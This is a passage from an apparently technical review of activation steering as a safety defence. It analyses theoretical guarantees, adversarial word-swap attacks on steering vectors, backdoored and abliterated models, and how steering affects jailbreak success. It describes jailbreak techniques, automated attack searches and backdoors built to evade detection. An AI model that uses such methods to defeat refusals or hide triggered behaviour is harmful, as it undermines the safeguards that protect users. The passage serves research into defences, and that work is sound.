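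Even these figures are too optimistic, because the theorem in the main text contains an error. Steering raises the score of each aligned answer relative to each misaligned one by at least Δλr. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the log-odds also rise by at least Δλr, which is half of what the theorem states. The proof in the paper's appendix ends with the correct term, Δλr/2, inside the tanh.

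| Chance of an aligned answer without steering | Guaranteed chance, theorem as stated | Guaranteed chance, as the appendix proves it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.97% | 98% |
| 1% | 97% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 23% | 0.5% |

Wolf and colleagues ran their experiments on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found their steering vectors by principal component analysis on 128 pairs of prompts. They steered the base models towards harmlessness and away from racism, and the chat models the opposite way. B followed a tanh-shaped curve as the steering strength rose, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change its sign.

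That confirms the shape of the curve but not the size of the guarantee. When the researchers fitted the curves with Δλ as a free parameter, they got values from 0.5 to 3. When they estimated Δλ directly, from how far steering separated the scores of good and bad answers, they got 0.1 to 0.4. They attribute the gap to the fact that the direct estimate had to hold over the whole range of steering strengths, while most of the change in behaviour happened in a narrow part of it. But a guarantee has to use the lower estimates. With Δλ = 0.3 and r = 4, the corrected bound guarantees an increase in the chance of an aligned answer from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent.

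### The price in helpfulness

If a larger r always helps, a developer might simply set it very high. The second theorem in the 2024 paper shows what that costs. It takes questions unrelated to the steered behaviour and assumes that, for these, the shift in the final activation is random with respect to right and wrong answers. With high probability, the chance of a correct answer is then at most

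P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 + k²r²/2))

where P₀ is the chance without steering, k measures how much noise steering adds to the scores, and c, which is at most 1, allows for looseness in the bound.

The square arises because steering acts as noise on the scores of wrong answers, raising some and lowering others. Raising a score by x multiplies the answer's weight by e^x, and lowering it by x multiplies the weight by e^(−x). The average of these two factors is about 1 + x²/2, so the first-order effects cancel but the wrong answers still gain a little weight overall.

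For a question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time, with k = 0.5 and c = 1, the ceiling is 89 per cent at strength 1, 75 per cent at strength 4 and 40 per cent at strength 10. Wolf and colleagues measured the predicted parabola on multiple-choice questions in law, genetics and computer science, with k between 0.33 and 0.66, and found a similar curve on a set of programming problems. At strength 2.5 the loss was still modest. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives a quadratic loss from a different simplified model and finds that prediction error on ordinary web text rose in a U-shape around zero strength in every language model tested.

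For small r, then, alignment improves in proportion to r while helpfulness falls with r², and Wolf and colleagues conclude that gentle steering is a good trade-off. This is true for queries where the model is about as likely to give an aligned answer as a misaligned one. The initial slope of the tanh curve is proportional to 1 − B₀², which is 1 when the two are equally likely, 0.04 when the aligned answer has a 1 per cent chance and 0.0004 when it has a 0.01 per cent chance. An attack that makes aligned answers unlikely therefore moves the model onto the flat part of the curve, where a little steering barely improves alignment.

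The strength that the paper's proof requires also grows with log N for an answer of N tokens, because the steering has to work at every step. Suppose Δλ = 1 and the aligned share starts at 1 per cent. To keep the chance of going wrong in a 1,000-token answer to at most 10 per cent, the proof requires a strength of about 13.8. At that strength, the formula above caps the 90 per cent question at 27 per cent, though the formula may not hold so far from zero.

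### One strength, fixed before the attack

Wolf and colleagues conclude from their first theorem that, for any adversarial attack, strong enough steering produces an aligned response. They call this an inherent advantage of steering, in contrast to their 2023 result that prompts can always undo alignment.

Compare two statements:

- For every attack, there is a strength that suffices.
- There is a strength that suffices for every attack.

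The theorem supports only the first, and a deployed model needs the second. The developer picks one vector and one strength, releases the model, and the attacker then picks the prompt. To reach a target p\* from an unsteered chance p, the corrected bound requires a strength of

r ≥ (1/Δλ) × [log(p\*/(1 − p\*)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

which grows without limit as the attacker drives p towards zero.

The formal version of the claim, a corollary in the appendix, does not show that the sufficient strength depends on the individual prompt. It gives a sufficient strength in terms of a negative number γ for prompts whose behaviour expectation lies below γ. Read literally, one strength would cover all such prompts, however damaging. But the theorem's formula requires the prompt's own B₀, which can be far below γ. The worked example is a counterexample to the literal reading. At strength 4, the theorem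 guarantees an aligned share of 97 per cent for a prompt that starts at 1 per cent. The corollary would guarantee the same for a prompt that starts at 0.01 per cent, but the theorem guarantees only 23 per cent for that prompt.

Some fixed strength is enough for every prompt a model can read, because prompts have limited length and a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them and one is the worst. But that strength could be very large. If each sentence of an attack lowers the log-odds by 5, as in the example for the 2023 theorem, a hundred sentences lower them by 500. With Δλ = 1, the vector's strength would have to be around 500, which is too high for the model to remain useful.

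The two theories fit together once the vector stays fixed. Weights plus a constant vector are again a fixed function from prompts to probabilities, much like the frozen models of the 2023 paper. If both sets of assumptions hold, and the bad source accounts for the misaligned answers, the log-odds of an aligned answer after n hostile sentences are roughly

log((1 − w)/w) − βn + Δλr

and the steering makes the attacker write Δλr/β more sentences. With Δλr = 4 and β = 5, that is less than one.

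Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested almost exactly this sum. They filled the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answers yes-or-no questions in character, as a psychopath or a narcissist for instance, and steered the model towards or away from the same character. The log-odds of an in-character answer followed

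a × r + b + k × N^s

where N is the number of examples, s is less than 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Context and steering simply add. On steering strengths that they had left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five such characters. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to tip the model into character at a given strength, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering away from the character pushed the tipping point to a larger N.

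This is the best evidence that a fixed vector measurably delays an attacker. An s below 1 also helps the defender a little, because later examples count for less. If s were 0.5, a vector that doubled the deficit in log-odds would quadruple the number of examples an attacker needs. But the attacker in this experiment only adds more examples of one kind, and a search over wordings could find text that shifts the log-odds faster. The additive rule also failed at large strengths, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

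A defender could avoid the problem by choosing the strength after reading the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend something similar for ordinary use because, in their theory, the best strength varies by prompt. Choosing the strength this way would make the first statement a usable guarantee if the system could estimate from the prompt how far the attack had lowered the aligned share. The attacker could then try to make that estimate wrong.

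### Does the vector separate good answers from bad on every query?

The argument so far assumes that Δ is positive, meaning that on every query the shift raises every aligned answer above every misaligned one. If Δ is not positive, the theorem does not guarantee that any steering strength is enough, even against a single known attack.

Wolf and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that steering vectors come from contrasting good and bad examples, so they should separate good answers from bad. They checked this directly on only three harmful instructions per model, using only 40 likely tokens in each group, and measured the distance between the two groups' averages. The theorem depends on the smallest gap between any pair of good and bad tokens, and the average distance can be large even when a few pairs are in the wrong order.

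In their tests with harmful instructions, the model always chose its most likely token, so its behaviour on any single instruction should flip abruptly at some steering strength. The researchers explain that the curve is smooth because different instructions flip at different strengths. These were ordinary instructions from a fixed list, and no one had optimised them against the vector.

The assumption fails on anti-steerable inputs, where the vector moves behaviour in the wrong direction and a higher strength makes the problem worse. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) documents this problem. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from the same puzzle, that a single vector for a concept can work on one sample and fail on another.

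The 2024 paper does have a version of the theorem for imperfect vectors. It lets the vector misplace some bad answers, as long as their total probability is at most a small fraction δ of the probability of the aligned answers. The bound then survives, less an error ε, but only while

r < log(ε/2δ) / (Mλ)

where M is how far on the wrong side the misplaced answers can lie. Past this limit, steering may promote the misplaced bad answers faster than the good ones. Effective steering now has a maximum strength as well as a minimum, and one attack can move both.

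Suppose Δλ and Mλ are both 1, ε is 0.1, the aligned share is 1 per cent, and the misplaced answers have a total probability of one in ten million. Reaching a 90 per cent chance of an aligned answer (85 per cent after the allowance for error) takes a strength of at least 6.8, and the bound holds up to 8.5, so a strength of 7 works. Now suppose an attacker lowers the aligned share to 0.01 per cent without changing the misplaced answers. The minimum strength rises to 11.4. The maximum falls to 3.9, because δ is the probability of the misplaced answers divided by the aligned share, and it has grown a hundredfold. The theorem then no longer guarantees the target at any strength.

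The theorem also doesn't apply at very large strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the strength grows, the next-token probabilities of a standard transformer (the usual language-model design) stop depending on the prompt, whether adversarial or ordinary, and approach values fixed by the steering vector alone. When they steered for joy at strength 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

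The margin assumption rests on the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent concepts as directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues against this idea with two experiments. In the first, he trained a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, one of which makes the response negative in sentiment. In the second, he trained two vectors that each steer for a separate task, but whose sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

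The first experiment is relevant to the claim that some strength is enough. If the same direction can mean different things at different distances, a developer who increases the strength to counter a persistent attack may leave the range in which the vector promotes the intended behaviour. In the 2024 theorem's terms, Δ would hold at one value of r and fail at another.

Hewitt's experiments show that a vector's direction alone guarantees nothing, but they don't show that the vectors people actually use behave like his. He optimised his vectors to behave strangely, whereas a difference of means comes from ordinary contrasts between prompts. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages of activations more natural than vectors found by gradient descent, and he invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples. Within moderate ranges, though, the curves that Wolf and colleagues,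 Bigelow and colleagues and Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured for ordinary vectors were mostly smooth and S-shaped.

Defenders of linear methods can also point to the methods' record. Hewitt himself grants that additive steering and linear probes work well and that some directions may be truly linear. Recently, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a small Qwen model better at mathematics by editing its weights directly. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit amounts to steering along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Steering can evidently be useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler features. The feature for the intended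 concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

Good results of this kind could also be temporary, since *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that single-vector methods will break down as models become more capable. A higher average score in mathematics is also no evidence that the margin holds on every query, as it must.

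## How steering holds up when the input changes

The theorem for steered models assumes that the vector favours aligned answers on every query, but real vectors often fail to do so on ordinary, unaltered questions. The first systematic evidence came from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which a language model had written. Each set tests one trait, such as willingness to accept correction or a preference for small immediate rewards. For each trait, they made a difference-of-means vector from 40 per cent of the questions and tested it on another 50 per cent, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model.

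### Anti-steerable inputs

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each question separately, whereas earlier researchers had mostly reported averages. They took the model's score for the answer that shows the trait, subtracted its score for the other answer, and recorded this logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the seven points, and questions with a negative slope are called anti-steerable inputs.

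For every trait, steerability varied widely from question to question. Most questions about accepting correction lay near a high median, though with considerable spread, while those about preferring immediate rewards split into two clusters. In several sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, so a vector can have a positive average effect on a trait while pushing nearly half of the answers the wrong way.

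The answer format explains part of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that the answer showing the trait was "A" as often as "B" and, in the yes/no sets, "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still worked better for some answers than for others. The vector for accepting correction was more effective when the answer showing the trait was "B", and the one for self-awareness when it was "A". In the yes/no sets, vectors tended to work better when that answer was "Yes". These differences account for much of the variation between questions for some traits and little of it for others. Recalibrating the model's general preference for a letter doesn't help, because that changes where the line starts but not its slope.

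It may seem odd that a vector made from a set of questions can work against so many questions of the same kind, but averaging allows it. Write dᵢ for the difference between the two activations on question i, so that the steering vector v is the mean of all the dᵢ. The dot product dᵢ · v is positive if v points roughly the way question i needs, and negative if it points the other way. Its average over the training questions is

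(1/N) × Σ (dᵢ · v) = v · v

which can't be negative. So a difference of means always points the right way on average over its own training data, whatever it does to individual questions. Suppose half of the questions give the difference (4, 1) and the other half give (−2, 1). The steering vector is then (1, 1), and the dot products are 5 and −1. The vector suits the first half and works against the second, and the average of 2 gives no hint of it.

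Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts. They extracted a vector from plain prompts, then applied it to prompts with added instructions to show or suppress the trait, placed in the system prompt or before the question. Where steering worked well for a trait on plain prompts, it mostly worked well on the changed ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effect was weaker on average on the changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

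Vectors also carried over better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. The relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the gap in behaviour and the success of the transfer), but it is a problem because people most want steering where a model doesn't already behave as they wish. Largely the same traits were steerable in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on plain prompts, despite the models' different sizes, designs and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the question set. If so, a developer can't expect to fix an unreliable vector by moving it to another model.

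### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

A developer would want to know whether a vector is unreliable before using it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for warning signs in the activations used to make the vector. He used the same Llama 2 model and 36 sets of questions from the same collection. He made each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500.

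His first measure is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between v and the individual differences dᵢ. In the example above, the cosines are 0.86 for one half of the questions and −0.32 for the other, so the average is 0.27. If every question gave the same difference, the average would be 1. His second measure is separation. Braun draws a line through the mean activation of the answers that show the trait and the mean of those that don't, projects every activation onto it, and measures how much the two groups overlap. Steering was more reliable for traits with higher agreement and clearer separation.

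A developer can compute both measures from the training activations before steering anything. The measures rank traits but don't identify the inputs on which a given vector will fail. A vector with good scores can still have anti-steerable inputs, and someone searching for failures only needs to find those.

Braun also tried to improve the vectors by writing the training prompts in seven different ways. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well, and traits that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. He concludes that a single direction is too simple an approximation of how the model represents some of these traits. This is plausible and would explain why rewriting the prompts didn't help. But Tan and colleagues list other possible reasons for unsteerable traits, including small or poor question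 sets, and these explanations are hard to distinguish by comparing 36 traits in one model.

### A search for small edits

Neither study included an adversary. Le and Le used the search programs described earlier as one. They tested five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (four Qwen models and one Llama) on six traits from the same collection of questions: following a religion, conscientiousness, self-improvement, building alliances, maximising one's impact and self-awareness. For each trait, they made the vectors from 800 yes/no questions and attacked 100 others.

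The comparison covered four steering methods. Three add a fixed vector, derived from a difference of means, principal component analysis (PCA) or a trained probe. The fourth, ODESteer, learns a function that scores how desirable an activation is, then moves each activation towards a higher score in ten small steps. The change it makes therefore depends on the input, so one might expect it to hold up better when the input changes.

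The edits came from three established programs. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, TextBugger mostly alters single characters, and BERT-Attack uses a second language model to suggest words that fit the context. Each edited question had to score high enough on an automatic measure of how close its meaning was to the original.

Le and Le define the steering gain on a question as

gain = (logit difference with steering) − (logit difference without steering)

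with both terms measured on the same text. Two measures follow from it. Directional robustness is the share of questions on which the gain is positive after the edits, so that steering still pushes the right way. The strength reduction rate is the share on which the gain is smaller after the edits than before. The researchers compute both over what they call the steerable set, the questions on which the steered model gave the intended answer a probability above 0.3 before any edits.

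An attack counts as successful if it lowers that probability to 0.3 or below. Depending on the model, method and trait, the attacks succeeded on 36 to 95 per cent of all questions. The study's headline figure comes from a PCA vector for self-improvement in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where directional robustness fell by 64 percentage points, from 74 to 10 per cent. The full results contain one slightly larger fall, from 93 to 28 per cent, for a difference-of-means vector in the same model.

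These are the extremes. The study has 120 combinations of model, method and trait, and in exactly half of them directional robustness fell by five points or less, stayed the same or rose. It fell by 30 points or more in 27, of which 14 involve the 14-billion-parameter model. Averaging the published rates over the four methods and six traits gives a fairer picture:

| Model | Steering pushes the right way, original text | Steering pushes the right way, edited text | Steering weaker after the edits |
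|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 44% | 42% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 64% | 50% | 85% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 66% | 34% | 80% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 57% | 48% | 57% |

No method held up best in every case, and ODESteer's adaptive push did not consistently protect it from changes in the input. On the 14-billion-parameter model, ODESteer's average fell from 61 to 27 per cent, while the probe's fell from 69 to 49 per cent.

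### What the search measured

The strength reduction rate is a strict measure because it counts any weakening, however slight, as a failure. Edits that changed the gain at random would lower it about half the time, so a rate near 50 per cent is not evidence of damage. Many of the results for the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models support Le and Le's claim that perturbation weakens steering on nearly every steerable input, but the rest do not. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the edits strengthened steering slightly more often than they weakened it.

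In about half of the 120 combinations, steering pushed the right way on only 45 to 55 per cent of questions even with the original, unedited text. (The "steerable set" can include questions on which steering pushed the wrong way because it depends on the steered model's answer, which the steering may not have caused.) Le and Le describe these vectors as being at chance, which leaves directional robustness little room to fall. Many of the values are exactly 50 per cent, and the answer bias that Tan and colleagues found might explain why. If "Yes" is the intended answer to half of the questions, a vector that pushes every answer towards "Yes" helps with that half and hurts with the other. Le and Le didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, many of these vectors had captured a preference for a particular answer word instead of the intended trait.

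The steering was also weak. Le and Le defined PCA vectors to have length one and applied all the fixed vectors at a strength of 1, which is lower than either strength Joad and colleagues had used with vectors of the same length. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the intended answer was 0.81 both with the PCA vector for conscientiousness and without steering.

The study's biggest gap is that Le and Le didn't run the same search against unsteered models, whose confidence they give only for the original questions. Word-swapping attacks have worked on unsteered language models for years, so a flipped answer may reflect the model's own sensitivity to wording. On conscientiousness in the 14-billion-parameter model, the attacks succeeded on 90 per cent of questions with the PCA vector, which had not moved the average. The rate was the same with the difference-of-means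 vector, which had raised the average to 0.87. This suggests that the attacks mostly overturned the model's own answers and had little to do with the vector, though the comparison isn't a clean control, because the PCA vector may have raised some answers and lowered others.

Another difficulty is that the programs stop searching as soon as the probability of the intended answer drops below 0.3. Le and Le report that confidence collapsed to near or below 0.25 whatever its starting level, but a search that stops just under 0.3 will tend to produce such a figure. How much further the probability could have fallen can't be inferred from the final level. The collapse was also not quite universal, as the average for a PCA vector for building alliances fell only to 0.38. The number of edits needed to bring the probability below 0.3 would be more informative, particularly next to the same number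 for an unsteered model.

Directional robustness is the best evidence in the study because it subtracts the unsteered model's score on the same edited text. Its fall from 66 to 34 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model therefore can't be due only to the edits changing the model's unsteered answers. Steering did not help on two thirds of the edited questions. The programs selected edits for a low steered probability, which favours wordings on which the vector happens to do badly, but a worst-case test is supposed to do that. The result doesn't show how well the vectors would work on typing errors and rephrasings that nobody had selected, which random edits of the same size would have tested.

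Some of the edits may also change the meaning of the input. A change from "I would follow the teachings of a religion" to "I would study the teachings of a religion" may pass an automatic similarity check, although a person could reasonably answer "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. In a yes/no task, changing one such word can cause a correct response to be scored as a failure.

### Choosing the layer and repairing the vector

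Le and Le ran a second experiment on the choice of layer. They used LayerNavigator, which scores each layer by adding two quantities: how well the activations with and without the trait are separated, and how consistently the individual pairs line up with the overall direction. Braun found that two similar properties predict reliable steering, so the experiment also tests whether such measures hold up under small changes in wording.

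When the researchers edited every training question and extracted the steering vectors again, the top-scoring layer often moved, by up to 17 layers according to the paper's summary and up to 21 in its full results. For the PCA vector for following a religion in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, LayerNavigator's choice was one layer from the best one with the original text and 14 layers away with the edited text. The method sometimes chose poorly even with the original text. In the 30-billion-parameter model, its choice for the same trait was 35 layers from the best one with the original text and 10 layers away with the edited text.

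This fragility differs from the first because the developer fixes the layer before release, so a user can't move it by rewording a question. The shifts matter to developers, who may end up with a poor layer if their training questions are messy. Anderson and colleagues found that a difference of means tolerates some bad data, but they corrupted only a fraction of the examples, whereas Le and Le edited all of them.

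Vectors made from the edited questions recovered some of the lost effect on edited test questions. The gains were clearest for PCA and the difference of means in the medium and large models, smaller for the probe, and almost absent for ODESteer. Performance on the original questions mostly stayed the same. LayerNavigator often missed the layer where the new vectors worked best, so a developer who relied on it would lose much of the benefit.

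Even this partial recovery may overstate how well the new vectors resist edits. Le and Le used a static attack, testing the new vectors on edited questions that the programs had found by attacking the old ones. An adaptive attack would run the search again with the new vector in place, and it would probably find other edits that work.

These edits are all small. Larger changes raise other problems. Activation thresholds set in one language can fail in another, and jailbreak searches can run without having to keep the original wording.

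### Behaviour behind a hidden trigger

A change of input does the most damage when someone has trained the model to respond to it. An attacker can train a model to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual word. The trigger can also be a style, as in one example from *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, where the question is rewritten in exaggerated Gen Z slang. A backdoored model resembles Spiked, the imaginary model with a single bad input, except that the attacker already knows the input.

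In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are copies of open models from which someone has removed the refusal direction. Over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names, and some have had millions of downloads. Most come from individuals. Anyone could add a backdoor while removing the refusals, and a comparison with the original weights would not easily expose it, because removing the refusals also changes the weights.

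Someone who downloads a backdoored model doesn't know the trigger, so they would want a general direction for hidden bad behaviour. Harabor and colleagues built one from the six questions in the Anthropic post "Simple probes can catch sleeper agents", but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

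This result is useful because it includes a comparison with random directions. A strong enough push in any direction disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may well stop responding to its trigger. Without the random baseline, a reduction in the backdoor behaviour could have been mistaken for a success. The result also separates two uses of a direction that people easily confuse, detection and steering. Anthropic meant the probe to detect sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears, as the title of its post indicates. A direction along which activations differ can be a good detector even if moving the activations along it doesn't change what the model does.

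A steering direction built from the trigger worked better. But a user who knew the trigger would have little need for steering, because an ordinary filter could remove the trigger from the input.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues report more success. They found that steering vectors made about 80 per cent of backdoored responses safe, and that they could transfer the vectors between models by learning a mapping from one model's activations to the other's. However, they worked with models fine-tuned on the same backdoor dataset, so they had much more information than someone who downloads a suspicious model would have. The remaining 20 per cent also matters more than it would in ordinary use, because the person who planted the backdoor can choose when and how often to trigger it. If each triggered request had an independent one-in-five chance of an unsafe response, ten requests would produce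 at least one unsafe response 89 per cent of the time.

*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (2026) describes a method that depends less on knowing what to contrast. It compares pairs of prompts that both carry the backdoor. The prompts in a pair can contain the same harmless meaning in different proportions, and the method uses this difference to find a direction that steers the model back towards harmless output. It protected effectively against several leading backdoor attacks and could do better than ordinary contrastive steering. This result is the strongest reason not to generalise from *Ghost Hunt*, which tested only simple directions. Judging by the paper's summary, the attacks weren't designed to evade this defence, so an adaptive attacker might do better against it.

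Attackers can adapt. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* includes adversarial backdoors, which the researchers made by training a model to match a clean model's activations on triggered inputs. To the extent that this training succeeds, there is no difference in those activations from which to make a steering vector. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* presents a benchmark that also includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. It found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. A developer may therefore know that a model is unsafe without knowing what to steer against.

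Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The vector disturbs every token the model generates, and a paragraph has hundreds of tokens while a choice between "A" and "B" has only one. The same problem applies to the experiments by Tan and colleagues, Braun, and Le and Le, which all scored single-token answers to fixed questions. Their results show how often a vector shifts a choice the right way, but a vector that passed all their tests could still leave the model unable to write a usable reply.

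## How steering changes resistance to jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets a model to give a harmful answer that it refuses to give when asked plainly. Jailbreaks are a harder test of steering than yes/no questions, because the model writes a full reply and the attacker has usually chosen wording that works. Developers can use steering to defend against jailbreaks, but steering a model for some other purpose can accidentally weaken its refusals and make jailbreaks easier.

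### Subtracting a jailbreak

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) provide the best evidence that steering helps, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They collected 26 types of jailbreak, including role-play, requests for a poem or a Wikipedia article, and meaningless strings of characters found by automated search. For each type that worked well, they subtracted the mean activation for 282 plain requests from the mean activation for the same requests with the jailbreak. The resulting difference-of-means vector represents what the jailbreak does to the model's internal state, so subtracting it should undo the jailbreak.

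They tested this on seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, steering one middle layer at a strength of −1. For each model, the test prompts were up to 20 jailbreaks of each type that had already worked on it, so the success rate before steering was 100 per cent. They tested each vector against its own type of jailbreak and all the others.

| Model | Still successful, average over the jailbreak vectors | Still successful, random vector of the same length |
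|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14% | 57% |

The vectors worked well even against types of jailbreak they were not made from. In the three models where the researchers tested a vector made from the meaningless strings, it stopped every jailbreak of every type. This matters for a defence because developers can't collect examples of jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. The results with random vectors show that some jailbreaks fail after any disturbance, but the gap between the two columns is far too large for disturbance alone to explain.

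The vectors also point partly away from the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. When Ball and colleagues removed that component from the vectors, the success rate rose back to 48, 40 and 30 per cent in the two Vicuna models and Qwen, but only to 7 per cent in MPT. Many jailbreaks therefore seem to work largely by making a request look less harmful to the model.

The defence also lowered accuracy on MMLU, by at most 2.8 points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models, and 16 in Qwen, where the vectors had stopped almost every jailbreak. A better choice of layer and strength might reduce the loss, since the researchers tried only one setting for this test.

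A more serious limitation is that the jailbreaks had succeeded against the unsteered models, and nobody searched for new ones with the vector in place. *AlphaSteer* (2025) has the same limitation, because it also used a selected list of jailbreaks. Its method, which tries to steer harmful prompts towards refusal while leaving harmless ones alone, blocked over 90 per cent of them on average. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt blocked all of them in most cases.

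### Steering for usefulness

Most developers who steer a model will do so for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied the case of a developer who uses harmless data to steer a model towards being more useful, then offers it to the public. The attacker can send text and read the replies, but can't see or change the steering.

One kind of vector, the compliance vector, is meant to stop a model from refusing innocent requests. It is computed with principal component analysis from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. The other, the JSON vector, is meant to make a model write its answers in JSON, a standard format for structured data. It is the difference between the model's mean activations with and without an added instruction to use JSON, taken over 400 requests.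 Its strength varies with the input so that each activation's component along the vector matches the average for JSON prompts.

The researchers then tested three models on the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench test set, first directly and then through CoP. CoP is an automated search that rewrites each request using combinations of persuasive techniques and adapts based on the steered model's replies.

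| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Usefulness* | | | |
| Harmless requests refused, unsteered | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Valid JSON, unsteered | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Valid JSON, JSON vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |
| *Attack success, direct requests* | | | |
| Unsteered | 0% | 2% | 3.2% |
| JSON vector | 11.5% | 20% | 15.5% |
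| Compliance vector | 16% | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| *Attack success, CoP search* | | | |
| Unsteered | 77% | 71% | 71% |
| JSON vector | 88.8% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Compliance vector | 94.2% | 81.2% | 93.5% |

The trade-off was worst for Llama 3. The compliance vector made it answer only two more harmless requests in every hundred, but raised the share of direct harmful requests it answered from 2 per cent to 38.5 per cent. The JSON vector's effect is more surprising because the vector has no obvious connection with safety.

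In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the compliance vector raised the success rate of direct requests by 16, 36.5 and 22 points in the three models, and that of the search by 17, 10 and 22.5 points. They call steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks, but these figures don't quite show that, because the increase was about as large without a search as with one, or larger. However, the search already succeeded on most requests without steering, so its success rate had little room to rise. Of the requests on which the search had failed, it succeeded on about three quarters in Llama 2 and Gemma, and about a third in Llama 3, once the compliance vector was added.

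The evidence from the other two searches, PAIR and TAP, is limited. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a request in response to the model's replies, and TAP explores a branching tree of rewrites. Both were tested only on Llama 2, with 50 requests. The compliance vector raised PAIR's success rate from 10 to 20 per cent and TAP's from 20 to 34 per cent, while the JSON vector raised them to 14 and 26 per cent. All four changes are increases, but the smallest amounts to two requests.

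The compliance results may exaggerate the accidental harm because of how the researchers chose the compliance vector's strength. They looked for a value that gave good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate, but they measured the refusal rate on harmful questions, from a test set called SorryBench. A developer with only innocent aims would have measured it on harmless questions and might have chosen a lower strength. This objection doesn't apply to the JSON vector, because its strength follows from a formula and the researchers chose its layer to produce valid JSON.

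The verdicts come from automated judges, whose results can differ widely. On SorryBench, unsteered Llama 3 refused 25 per cent of harmful questions according to one judge and 86 per cent according to another. The compliance vector lowered refusal rates in all three models under both judges. The JSON vector lowered them by 2 to 15 points under the first judge and by 3 to 5 under the second. There is good evidence that steering for compliance weakens refusal, at least at this strength, but the size of the JSON effect is much less certain.

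### From harmless data to fewer refusals

Xiong and colleagues offer an explanation in two parts, and the first concerns the opening words of a reply. Since each token depends on those before it, the probability of a whole reply is a product:

P(reply | prompt) = P(first k tokens | prompt) × P(remaining tokens | prompt, first k tokens)

According to an earlier hypothesis, safety training mostly affects the first factor. A trained model is very likely to open with an apology, and a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. But if the model starts its reply some other way, little in the second factor stops it from complying. A vector that favours helpful openings, or an opening brace in JSON, would then greatly weaken the model's resistance to jailbreaks while changing only a few tokens.

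To test this, the researchers took 125 harmful requests with harmful replies and compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models at each position. The difference was largest over the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that the early tokens caused the later harm. Steering only the first few tokens, or all tokens except those, would have tested that more directly.

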